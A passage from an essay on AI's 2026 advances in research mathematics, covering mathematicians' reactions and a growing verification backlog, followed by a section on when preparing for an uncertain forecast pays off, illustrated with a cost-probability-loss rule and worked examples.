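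The experts who judged the work also had no obvious reason to exaggerate its quality, and their praise is unusually credible because their own expertise may be losing its value. *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), published on the website Proofs and Prompts, collected mathematicians' first responses to the October release. Tim Santens had considered the result on the zeta function "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer was stunned to recognise one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two very different problems.

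Even in mathematics, checking can fall behind. Bloom complains about papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human will ever read, in which AI generated, checked and wrote up the proof. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that submissions of new papers had doubled in some areas in less than a year, but that the value of the extra work was hard to measure. A count of papers would therefore have been a much weaker guide to progress than a list of famous problems.

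All of this concerns capability. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results but had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in them would eventually find some. The year's events are strong evidence against the argument, based on the October 2025 blunder, that AI could not do original mathematics. They are much weaker evidence about the economy, because Lean can check a proof but not a company's reorganisation, and people can always claim that a failed economic forecast is only late.

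### Believing a forecast and acting on it

People often argue about a forecast as if they had to believe it before they could do anything about it. But it can make sense to prepare for something that probably won't happen, as anyone with fire insurance knows. If an event has probability p, and preparing for it costs C and would avoid a loss of L, then preparation is worthwhile on average when

C < p × L

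Suppose a firm would lose $1 million if AI transformed its market and the firm was unprepared. If preparing costs $100,000 and prevents the whole loss, it is worthwhile whenever the probability of that transformation is above 10%. In the first example, the estimated probability of a large impact was 30% at the start, 31% after the promoter's prediction and 63% after the measurement. All three are above 10%, so the firm should prepare even if its managers still disagree about AI. If preparing costs $500,000, the threshold is 50%, and only the measurement changes the decision. At $800,000 the threshold is 80%, so the firm should not prepare even after the measurement.

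A probability that easily justifies retraining some staff may be far too low to justify $10 billion of debt. An investor who is 70% confident in AI may still want to limit losses in case the forecast is wrong. A company that lays cable or builds data centres is betting heavily on the forecast, and can be ruined if demand arrives five years late.

If better evidence will arrive next year and preparation can wait until then, waiting is often better than acting now. But waiting is a mistake if preparation takes longer than the likely time between the warning and the impact.

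Promoters can exaggerate the size of a loss (L) as easily as its probability (p). If someone claims the loss would be a thousand times larger, the formula seems to justify spending a thousand times as much, even when the probability is tiny and nobody can estimate it well. So the size of the loss needs independent evidence too, and the rule is most dependable when the costs and losses are moderate and the person deciding can check them.

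Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service and almost completed a master's degree in mathematics, faced a decision like this in 2024. He could still do better mathematics than AI, but he didn't know whether that would be true in one year, two or five. He took six months off work to finish his own projects before AI might overtake him. He didn't need to be sure that it would, and he would have enjoyed the mathematics even if it hadn't.
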